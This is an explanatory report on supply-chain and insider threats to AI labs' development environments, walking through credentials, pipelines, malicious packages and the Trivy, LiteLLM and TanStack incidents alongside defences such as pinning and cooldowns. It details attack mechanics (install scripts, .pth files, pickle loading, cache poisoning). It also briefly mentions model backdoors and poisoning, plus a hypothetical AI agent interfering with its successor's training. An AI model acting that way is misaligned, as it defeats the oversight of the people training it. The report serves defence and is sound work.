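# Supply-chain and insider threats to AI development environments

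## What an AI lab has to protect, and from whom

An AI lab's development environment consists of the repositories, laptops, pipelines, clusters and accounts that the lab uses to write, train and release its models. Two kinds of attack bypass its outer defences. A supply-chain attack comes through something the lab takes from others, such as an open-source package or a build service. An insider threat comes from someone who already has access, such as an employee or a contractor. Banks and software firms face both too, but an AI lab differs mostly in what it could lose. Some of its files are very expensive to produce and immediately usable by a thief, and its know-how is sometimes brief enough for one person to remember.

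### One change, from laptop to released model

Suppose an engineer wants to make a twenty-line change to how a training program shuffles its data. She works on her laptop, perhaps using a coding agent (an AI model that reads, writes and runs code with some of a developer's access) to write most of the change. The laptop also holds the program's dependencies, the outside code it needs in order to run. She chose some of these herself, but many more were installed because other packages needed them.

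Her credentials are there as well. These are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program act on a system. *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), joint guidance from NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, gives four examples of what attackers steal from developers: a personal access token, an SSH key (a file that identifies the developer to remote machines), a browser cookie from a session that is still open, and a password. An attacker with any of these may be able to reach the lab's code under her name.

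A developer sends her change to the repository, which stores every version of the code and records who changed what. Ordinary accounts can read the code and propose changes. An administrator's account on the server that hosts the repository can do much more, and NSA and CISA list it among the usual targets. An attacker who broke into the server hosting the source code of the PHP programming language inserted two malicious changes there directly. The case is cited in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that matches the links of a software supply chain with real attacks on them.

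Next a colleague reviews the twenty lines and approves them. The credential at this step is the colleague's account, which has permission to approve changes. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor with repository access pushed a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. According to SLSA, a second reviewer could have caught it.

Approval sets off the CI/CD pipeline, the automation that tests, builds and publishes software whenever its code changes. Building turns source code, which people read, into a program that a machine can run. The pipeline works unattended, so it needs its own secrets: keys to databases, other code and the systems where it installs the result. That can make it a better target than any one laptop. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders planted code on the build platform that added malicious behaviour during each build, so a reviewer who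 read the source would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company restricted who could create, access or trigger its infrastructure pipelines because those pipelines could access secrets.

The finished product of a build is called an artifact. It can be a package, a model file, or a container image, which is a program bundled with everything it needs to run. The lab uses two more credentials to release it, a signing key that marks the artifact as the lab's own and an upload credential that puts it where others will fetch it. At Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious artifact to the location customers downloaded from.

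The new code then runs as part of a training job on a cluster, a large group of linked processors. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, a job advertisement, describes infrastructure that includes GPU supercomputers, several clouds, firmware, storage, the Kubernetes software that assigns work to machines, and the access paths to model weights. The job runs under a service account, an identity made for a program rather than a person, which can read the training data and write out the weights. The engineer's twenty lines have gained access at nearly every step since they left her laptop, and they now run with permissions that she may not have herself.

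The last asset to protect is the released model. The lab copies the weights to machines that answer users' requests, and those machines need credentials to load them. The lab can't isolate the weights completely and still use them. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* explains that users' requests have to reach the machines that host the weights, and that researchers need weights on their own infrastructure to develop new models.

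### The assets, and three ways to harm them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Abusing a stolen model costs far less than making one, according to a comparison in RAND's study of how to secure weights (2024). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Besides the weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These prices are from 2024.

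Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to these insights and argues that some are worth more than any single model, since a good training method improves every model that follows. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to make each later model more useful. To exploit a stolen insight, however, a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them, whereas using stolen weights requires much less.

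Training code is valuable because it contains many insights in written form and because an attacker who can alter it can alter the model. Data is valuable for the same two reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists training data and customer data alongside weights as critical assets. Signing keys are valuable mainly because other systems trust what they sign. Under SLSA, an engineer examines a build platform once, and software then automatically accepts records signed with that platform's key. A thief who copies the private key can therefore sign false records that the software will accept.

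An attacker can steal these assets, tamper with them or disrupt them, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) matches these three attacks to the classic triad of information security. Theft breaks confidentiality, as when someone copies the weights. Tampering breaks integrity, as when someone plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Disruption breaks availability, as when someone floods a data centre with traffic until it stops working. NSA and CISA say that people who attack pipelines have much the same aims, which are to insert malicious code, steal code and take applications out of service.

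Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of tampering with a model: sabotage, which aims to make it worse, and subversion, which aims to make it serve the attacker's ends. They consider subversion through post-training data (the examples that shape a model's behaviour after its main training) to be largely an insider's attack, since most of that data is private. An insider can also study the lab's filters and write poisoned examples to pass them. An outsider can poison the public web pages and code that go into the main training run without any access to the lab, but cannot tell what will survive the filtering.

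Banerjee and Aarne think tampering gets too little attention compared with the other two harms, outages and theft. They argue that companies already work to prevent outages because outages cost revenue, and that RAND has a framework for theft, but no equivalent framework maps the threats to integrity. Their claim about outages seems right for public services but weaker for slow damage inside the lab, such as a planted bug that wastes part of a training run, because customers don't complain about it. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks quite plausible but leave them out of their analysis.

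### Why weights can stay on a few servers and insights cannot

A frontier model's weights run to terabytes. Copying that much data takes time and shows up on a network, so a lab has some chance of noticing. RAND also argues that although many people at a lab use a model every day, hardly any of them need free access to the weights file. The lab can give them an interface that returns answers and makes copying hard. It can then keep weights only on servers and forbid them on laptops, which prevents attackers from getting the weights from a stolen or infected laptop. Even so, RAND counts five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organisation.

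None of this applies to insights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and some improvements take only a few sentences to explain. A lab that wants to use an improvement has to tell the researchers who refine it, the engineers who make it run fast and the staff who operate it. It then exists as code, as a design document, in chat messages, on slides for the leadership and in several people's heads, and each copy is open to a different attack. Participants in the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 thought that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. People can also steal information by looking at screens. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers captured sensitive information just by looking around in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes.

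Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against insights. Six are specific to insights, and most of those involve watching, listening or talking to people. The workshop's experts ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted job candidates and careless talk, as the top concern. There were only 20 experts, and their ratings are judgements, not counts of incidents. Regardless of their ratings, limiting how fast data can leave a server does not stop someone from leaking a paragraph they have memorised.

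### When an outside attack looks like an inside one

NSA and CISA define a software supply chain broadly, to include the outside code that goes into a program as well as the tools and procedures that developers use to make and release it. A supply-chain attack deliberately corrupts one of these to reach whoever relies on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term more broadly to include hardware altered in transit and vendors who hold a lab's information. An accidental bug in an outside package is a vulnerability rather than a supply-chain attack, because an attacker still has to find and exploit it, whereas a supply-chain attack delivers a product that is already compromised.

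An insider is someone whose authorised access can be used, knowingly or not, to harm the organisation, so the term describes a position and does not accuse anyone. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* applies the term "insider threat" to access that a person uses "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the agency's updated guide covers malice, negligence and unintentional acts.

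The definitions can be hard to keep apart when one follows an attack through. In a hypothetical case, a stranger takes over the account of the author of a small charting package and adds a few lines of code to the latest version. When an engineer installs that version, the code runs, finds the engineer's repository token and sends it to the stranger. So far, this is only a supply-chain attack.

That night the stranger uses the token to copy the lab's training code. The access log, which records who did what to which system and when, shows a valid token, the engineer's name, and repositories she opens every week. Anyone reading it would conclude that she was either working late or stealing, when all she had done was update a charting package. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities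 on Radar* that when the credentials are legitimate, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

RAND concludes that measures that reduce the risk from insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders, so a lab that trusts all its employees still has reason to limit what each account can do. An insider attack on one organization can also be a supply-chain attack on others. The SushiSwap contractor was an insider to the project, but anyone who relied on its code received the malicious change through their supply chain. A lab that publishes packages and models can expose its users to the same risk.

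### Five classes of attacker

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which can likely stop the class of attack with the same number.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the lab |
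| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million (an insider has far less) | Syndicates: major infrastructure, no access. Insiders: significant access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
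| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A skilled hacker group's attacks on random targets belong in class 2, but the same group may reach class 3 when it picks one victim and spends months on the attack. The most capable states can run more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, and reserve class 5 for a handful of priorities. Each class also includes the capabilities of those below it, so a state can do whatever a criminal gang can.

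Class 3 includes both syndicates and insiders, although a disgruntled researcher has neither a team of ten nor a million dollars. RAND groups them because robust defence against each requires about the same investment, but it acknowledges that the measures overlap only in part. A lab could spend enough to keep a syndicate out and remain exposed to its own staff, which is why RAND's third level combines the measures against both.

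RAND's scale has two limits. First, it measures attackers by headcount and money, but Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let many moderately skilled attackers pose threats that used to require a state's resources. If they are right, the scale's budget figures will become outdated. Second, RAND built the scale for theft, and other harms have different likely attackers. For tampering with models, Banerjee and Aarne rank states first, rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and omit crime syndicates because tampering offers little profit. They also add an attacker that RAND's table does not cover, an AI agent whose own goals lead it to interfere with the training of its successor.

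Attackers in a low class can still do harm. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated software supply-chain compromise as feasible for all five classes, even the lowest, an amateur with a few days and $1,000. An attacker needs only an account to publish a package, whereas corrupting hardware requires access to factories or shipping routes, or long-standing relationships.

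## Malicious code in the packages a lab installs

A compromised dependency is a package, or a single version of one, to which someone has deliberately added code meant to harm whoever installs it. A vulnerable dependency has an unintentional flaw. In 2021, for example, researchers discovered that Log4j, a widely used Java library for writing logs, would download and run code from any web address if it logged text in a certain format. Players of the game Minecraft could run code on the server by sending a chat message.

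Vulnerable packages and hijacked packages call for opposite responses. A lab can usually fix a vulnerable package by installing the newest version as soon as possible, but the newest version of a hijacked package is usually the one that contains the malware. Installing every update immediately therefore fixes flaws sooner but also makes the lab more likely to install malware.

### How malicious code gets into a package

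In the crudest method, an attacker publishes a package whose name differs by a letter or a hyphen from a popular one, then waits for somebody to mistype. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most of the malware on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, arrives in new packages that either have lookalike names or that attackers plan to persuade people to install. Users create 700 to 800 projects there every day, and the registry relies on outside researchers to help scan them.

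Dependency confusion works even when the victim spells the package name correctly. Many companies keep private packages on their own server. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on the public registry, an installer that looks in both places may pick the public one. This happened in December 2022 to PyTorch, a popular library for training AI models. Its test builds needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server, and an attacker put a package with that name on PyPI, the public registry. For about five days, people who installed those builds on Linux got the attacker's version, which copied files such as SSH keys off their machines.

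An attacker can also compromise a package that people already use. They can take over a maintainer's account and publish a malicious version under the package's real name, break into the automation that publishes the package, or replace the contents of a version that users already trust. PyPI calls this "injected" malware and says it spreads by stealing keys from developers who install it. Some of those keys can publish other packages, and the attacker uses them to infect those packages too.

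A lab can defend fairly well against lookalike packages and dependency confusion by keeping a list of permitted packages and making its own server the only source for private package names. The list does not stop malware injected into a legitimate package, because that package is already permitted.

### Why installing can be enough

A package can run code while it is being installed, before an engineer's program ever calls it. npm, the main registry and installer for JavaScript, lets a package specify scripts that run during installation, and Python's installer may run a build script when it has to assemble a package from source. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for a particular machine, but VentureBeat (2026) points out that they run before any scanner does. npm has recently restricted install scripts, but Red Sky Alliance reports that researchers at Checkmarx Zero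 have found malware that gets around the restriction.

Python can also run a package's code at startup. A file ending in .pth, placed in the folder where Python keeps installed packages, can contain a line of code that Python runs every time it starts. A malicious package only has to install such a file for its malware to run whenever the engineer opens a notebook, launches a training job or installs another package.

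Labs also load models that other people have trained, and some model files can run code too. Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which can include calling a function with arguments taken from the file. A loader that follows every instruction will run whatever code the file's author chose before the researcher has inspected the weights. PyTorch used pickle for saved models for years, and its newer versions accept only a restricted set of instructions by default. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a header that describes them. A safe format for the weights doesn't help if the model also comes with its own Python code, which the loading library runs if the user agrees. It also doesn't detect a backdoor trained into the model, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves.

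### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

Trivy is an open-source scanner, maintained by Aqua Security, that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it automatically in their CI/CD pipelines. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

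On 19 March the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and tampered with existing versions. Pipelines often run Trivy through small helper packages, which they refer to by version tag. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough control over the repository can move it. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on one helper and all seven on another, so pipelines that hadn't changed their settings in years began to run new code. To hide this, the attackers copied the names, dates and messages from the original entries onto the forged ones. The malicious code searched the build machine for secrets before starting the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The code contained the name of a known criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua Security considers the attribution plausible but notes that an attacker could have planted the name.

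One of the pipelines that ran Trivy belonged to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services and that people install 15 to 20 million times a week. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the project's own explanation of what went wrong. The pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and all its steps shared one environment that held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI. Trivy, a scanner that had no part in releasing the software, could therefore read those credentials.

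At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public repository. Both collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, while 1.82.8 added a .pth file that let any Python program on the machine trigger it. Developers who used 1.82.7 only to call models were therefore unaffected.

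A bug in the .pth malware exposed it. The malware started a new Python process, which read the .pth file and started another, and so on, until an engineer's laptop at FutureSearch stalled under 11,000 processes. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the engineer's investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent first diagnosed the processes as harmless tooling stuck in a loop, and found the malware at 11:40 only after further prodding. The engineer's main project was using an old, safe version of LiteLLM, but the infection came through a code editor, which had launched a separate tool that fetched the newest version six minutes after its upload.

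Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was among the victims. It confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack to Fortune (2026), which also mentioned unconfirmed reports that the intruders had obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, according to The Record's *mercor confirms security incident tied to litellm*, and Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the claim. VentureBeat reports that four terabytes were stolen, including references to Meta's training methods. The amount and contents of the stolen data are therefore much less certain than the breach itself. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026)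 reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

If the reports about training methods are right, labs may have lost algorithmic insights through a package that a supplier installed. No rule about a lab's own dependencies would have prevented that. A company that makes training data has to know something about what the data is for, so it also holds some of the lab's know-how.

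### How long the malware was online, and how many it reached

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch calculated 46 minutes, from the first upload to a quarantine at 11:25. Both figures are probably too low, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 and reported it. That fits PyPI's timeline, in which the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and the quarantine came 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. PyPI's figure is the most trustworthy because PyPI carried out the quarantine.

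The longer figures measure the period in which anyone who installed LiteLLM should suspect an infection. The workflow software project Apache Airflow warned users about installations between 10:39 and 13:38. LiteLLM extended the period to 16:00, by which time it and PyPI had deleted the files. The longest estimate, more than six hours, comes from a Google investigation that eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cites second-hand. A warning can reasonably cover more time than the release was public, because a company can keep installing a file from its own stored copy after the registry withdraws it. The figure of two and a half hours is suitable for judging how fast the registry reacted, but anyone deciding whether to replace passwords should use the longest period.

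The download counts differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack. Neither number is a count of victims, because one automated pipeline can download the same file many times a day, and version 1.82.7 stayed inactive on machines that never loaded the proxy server.

In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported a much larger claim from the threat-intelligence firm CloudSEK, that the attack had affected more than 2,500 organisations and 430,000 pipelines. CloudSEK had worked from about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stressed that CloudSEK's totals were not a victim count, and CloudSEK itself,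 as quoted by CPO Magazine, called them "reconstructed exposure". The pipeline figure looks especially doubtful. It is almost the same as the number of files, 433,909, in an archive that the security company Hudson Rock obtained. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), Hudson Rock could attribute 118,829 records of pipeline runs to 2,488 corporate domains, but a single pipeline that runs every hour could produce many such records.

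The attack's name may also be wrong. SOCRadar (2026), another threat-intelligence firm, found that 95 percent of the affected organisations were in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed, so they must have lost those secrets earlier, most likely to Trivy. Codekeeper's *Trivy Compromise, Not LiteLLM, Drove Most of the March Supply Chain Exposure* gives SOCRadar's total as 2,188 organisations, which would leave only about 110 whose data first appeared after the LiteLLM release. Some of the earlier victims may have installed LiteLLM too, and the attackers may hold data that nobody else has seen, but on this evidence most of the known exposure came from the Trivy scanner.

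### OpenAI's incident in May 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers who had hijacked the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. Two days later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that the malware had reached two employee devices. The attackers had accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and taken what OpenAI described as limited credential material. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and reported no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer data, altered its software or used the stolen credentials.

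The same repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. With one of these, a thief could try to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's own. OpenAI began replacing its certificates and worked with the platforms to block new approvals under the old ones. It told Mac users to update by 12 June, when it planned to revoke the old certificate. OpenAI's statement is unclear on whether the attackers copied any signing keys. It describes the replacement as a precaution but also lists the keys for four operating systems as "impacted". Replacing the certificates was sensible either way, and the case is a good argument against keeping signing keys where an infected laptop can reach them.

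After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had sped up the phased rollout of several controls, including a setting called minimumReleaseAge, which makes an installer refuse versions that are too new. The two devices did not yet have the new configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. Partial coverage is particularly weak against this sort of attack because a malicious release can compromise any unprotected machine that installs it. If a lab has 3,000 laptops and protects 99 percent of them, 30 are still vulnerable.

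### Pinning and lockfiles

A program can pin a dependency by naming the exact version it will use, or it can accept the newest version available or any version above a minimum. FutureSearch examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM and found that 88 percent would have accepted the malicious versions. Most of these set a minimum version and no maximum. Another 9 percent pinned a safe version, and 3 percent set a maximum low enough to exclude the malicious versions. PyPI estimates from its download rates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the project had pinned the packages inside it.

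A version number is only a name, however, and the Trivy attackers changed what the names pointed to. A lockfile addresses this by recording each package's version along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the installer refuses it. The lockfile also covers packages installed only because other packages need them. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for listing installed packages, does not produce a real lockfile, because it records names and versions without hashes. For helper packages like Trivy's, the equivalent is to refer to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code, instead of a tag. Aqua Security calls this the only reliable protection. GitHub, which hosts the code, had displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the forged tags.

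Pinning also keeps an earlier review valid. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. No review at installation could have caught it. The researchers wrote a harmless script that named a dependency without specifying a version. The dependency could also be harmless at that point, or not exist yet. An attacker could publish a malicious version weeks later, and the unchanged script would fetch it on its next run. Pinning the version would have prevented this attack with almost no effort.

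Still, a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, so a lockfile created during an attack can pin the malicious version. A lockfile also covers only the installations that use it, as the FutureSearch engineer discovered. If a lab publishes a library, its own lockfile doesn't protect the people who install it. Lockfiles also have to be updated eventually, and an update made during an attack can bring in malware. Apache Airflow's developers had lockfiles in March, but the project still warned that anyone who had deliberately updated to the newest versions during the attack might be infected.

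### Audits and isolated environments

A dependency audit lists everything a program installs and checks the list against records of known flaws and known malware. Some tools also scan the code for suspicious behaviour. Datadog, which makes one of these scanners, acknowledges that they detect malicious packages only when someone has written a rule for the signs a particular attacker leaves. Audits are more dependable after an attack, when a lab with an accurate inventory can find out in minutes which machines installed version 1.82.8. But an audit tool is also outside code, and in March 2026 attackers got in through one.

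Isolation limits what malicious code can reach once it runs. LiteLLM's scanner needed access to the code but not to the publishing credentials, so Dholakia and Jaff are splitting the pipeline into separate environments for tests, scans and releases. If they had done this earlier and kept the release keys out of the scanning environment, the compromised Trivy could have stolen little of value there. Aqua had kept its commercial product on a separate build system that shared no secrets with the open-source project, and the malicious Trivy release never entered it.

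*on dependency cooldowns* (2025), an essay on package security, recommends separating access to secrets from access to the network. Malware does less harm if it can read a key but cannot send it anywhere, or if it can reach the internet but finds no keys. This separation suits a training job, which has to read weights and data but seldom needs the open internet. It suits a laptop much less well, because an engineer needs both her credentials and a connection all day. For laptops, it is more practical to try unfamiliar packages and model files in a container or on a separate machine that holds no credentials.

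### Waiting before installing

A minimum release age, also called a cooldown, makes the installer skip any version published within the last few days and choose an older one. It relies on other people to find the malware in the meantime. Several package managers and update bots now offer the setting, as *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) notes. PyPI recommends setting it for a whole machine so that it applies to every installation by the installers it covers, and gives three days as an example.

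The March 2026 releases show the benefits and limits of a delay. The table includes telnyx, another Python package that the attackers poisoned in the same campaign.

| Release | Time available | 24-hour delay | 7-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours 20 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Moved tags on Trivy's main helper | About 12 hours | Misses it | Misses it |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
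| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |

The result for Trivy 0.69.4 assumes that the tool that fetched it enforced the delay. A script that downloads the program directly from a web page would not. The moved tags got past any delay because they belonged to old versions. Checking the dates on the code wouldn't have helped, since the attackers had copied those too. Pinning to a commit hash would have protected against the moved tags, so a lab needs both pinning and a delay.

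Judging by these cases alone, a one-day delay works as well as a seven-day delay. LiteLLM's next compromise, in October 2026, fits this pattern. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the malicious package stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The argument for a longer delay comes from older attacks. In *package managers need to cool down* (2026), security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week. He calculated that a 14-day delay would have stopped all but one. The sample is small and Woodruff chose it himself, but it includes attacks that a one-week delay would have missed.

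Delaying updates leaves a lab exposed for longer when the new version fixes a serious flaw. Suppose the maintainers of a web server library publish a fix at noon on Monday, and by midnight attackers have worked out how to exploit the flaw by comparing the old and new code. A lab with a 24-hour delay installs the fix at noon on Tuesday, after 12 hours of exposure. A lab with a seven-day delay installs it the following Monday, after six and a half days of exposure. The delay doesn't protect against flaws introduced by mistake, because, as Datadog points out, such flaws are in versions that passed any waiting period long ago.

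The usual answer is to exempt security updates from the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, two popular bots that propose updates, do this by default. The exemption works if somebody has published a notice of the flaw and the bot can match it to the fixed version. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without publishing a notice, the lab has to wait for the fix. Engineers can also override the delay by hand. The override that PyPI describes applies to a whole installation command, so it may also install brand-new versions of other packages that the lab hasn't locked. It is safer to exempt only the version that contains the fix and keep the other packages locked.

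For most labs, a delay of several days with a working exemption for security fixes seems better than a 24-hour delay without one. The longer delay protects against attacks that take days to discover, and the exemption avoids most of the harm from delaying those fixes. If a lab can't process security notices quickly, though, the shorter delay is better because its security fixes will be delayed too.

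### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install new versions depend on others who don't. It accepts that most attacks come to light within a few days, but considers the benefit to each user modest. Woodruff measured how long attacks lasted when most people installed new versions immediately, and *on dependency cooldowns* makes the related objection that nobody can say how long the same attacks would last if waiting were standard.

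The LiteLLM case supports the objection. A victim discovered the malware because a bug made it crash a laptop. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload, and no automated scanner had reported the package before then. If the attackers had written better code and everyone had been waiting to install the release, discovery could have taken much longer.

The TanStack attack suggests otherwise. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software pipelines, detected it within 20 minutes, according to VentureBeat. Reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered PyPI's automatic quarantine of telnyx. Scanning companies download new packages from the registry to inspect them, whether or not anyone else has installed them. A seven-day delay gives them more than a hundred times as long as it took to report LiteLLM. Some people will also always install early, because they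 need a new feature or have never changed the default setting.

So the objection is a good reason to doubt that a week's delay would stop eight in ten attacks if everyone adopted it, but a weak reason for an AI lab to stop waiting. A lab's laptops and pipelines hold credentials that give access to training code and weights, so they are a poor place to discover malware. A lab that wants to help detect malware can install new releases early on isolated machines that hold only fake credentials, and report any release that tries to steal them.

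Attackers can also learn to wait out these delays. On developers' machines, the malicious Trivy program installed a component that regularly checked a remote server for instructions. Aqua Security found that the server was returning only a link to a joke video on 20 March, but was delivering further malicious code by 22 March. An attacker could use the same method to hold back the entire theft for two weeks, until the package had passed everyone's delay. During those two weeks, a scanner might still find the code in the package that contacts the server, but nobody's laptop would crash and raise the alarm.

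## Attacks through the build and release pipeline

The attackers who published the malicious LiteLLM and TanStack packages had credentials that belonged to the projects' pipelines, so they did not have to log in as a maintainer. A CI/CD pipeline has its own privileges, separate from those of the engineers whose code it builds. It runs unattended and can usually publish or sign software, which most engineers cannot do from their own accounts. The people and machines that install the software accept it because it came from the pipeline, and rarely check what happened during the build.

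A workflow is a file that lists the jobs a pipeline should run and the events that start them, such as a new change or a release request. The file is normally in the same repository as the code, so anyone who can change the code can often change the pipeline too. A runner is the machine that carries out a job. Most jobs need the same packages every time, so the pipeline keeps copies in a build cache, which later jobs load instead of downloading the packages again.

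A pipeline can hold a permanent password for the registry where it publishes, as LiteLLM's did, or it can use a short-lived identity token. The pipeline service issues this token to a running job as a signed statement that the job belongs to, say, a particular project's release workflow. The registry has a list of which workflow may publish which package, and accepts the upload if the statement matches. A thief who copies the token has only a short time to use it. GitHub, which runs both the npm registry and the widely used pipeline service GitHub Actions, considers removing long-lived credentials from pipelines the most effective single step against these attacks, though TanStack had already taken that step before it was attacked.

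### How the TanStack attack worked

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by copying the repository (a fork), editing the copy and opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edit. GitHub normally runs a stranger's pull request with few privileges, and can require a maintainer's approval first. A workflow started by the pull_request_target trigger skips that approval and runs with the project's own privileges. This trigger is meant for harmless tasks such as labelling. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that one of the project's workflows used it to measure how a change would affect package size. The workflow had to build the stranger's code, and therefore run it, to take that measurement.

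The attacker forked TanStack's repository on 10 May 2026 and renamed the fork so that people searching for TanStack forks would miss it. The malicious commit listed its author as "claude", with an invented address, so it looked like the work of Anthropic's coding agent. At 10:49 UTC the next morning, the attacker opened a pull request and described it as simplifying some build code. TanStack's ordinary test workflow needed an approval that it never received, but the size-measuring workflow started immediately.

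The workflow's author had seen the danger and put the untrusted build in a separate job with read-only permissions. Those permissions restrict only the token a job uses to change the repository. The runner saves the build cache with a separate, internal token, and the project's pull_request_target jobs shared a cache with its release workflow. At 11:29 the job saved a poisoned 1.1-gigabyte cache under the name that the release workflow would look for. GitHub derived that name from the project's list of packages, so the cache's contents didn't affect it. Two minutes later, the attacker changed the pull request to match TanStack's existing code, closed it and deleted the branch. Anyone who opened the pull request afterwards saw no changed files. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* counts at least eight pushes over 12 hours, each of which ran the workflow and gave the attacker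 another chance to refine the cache.

The poisoned cache sat unused for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow and loaded the cache onto its runner. The malware read the runner's memory, found the identity token that the job could use for publishing, and uploaded packages directly to npm. It also broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and failed, but by then the malicious packages were already online. A second merge a minute after the first triggered the same sequence. Between 19:20 and 19:26, npm received 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. They had valid provenance because they had come from TanStack's release workflow.

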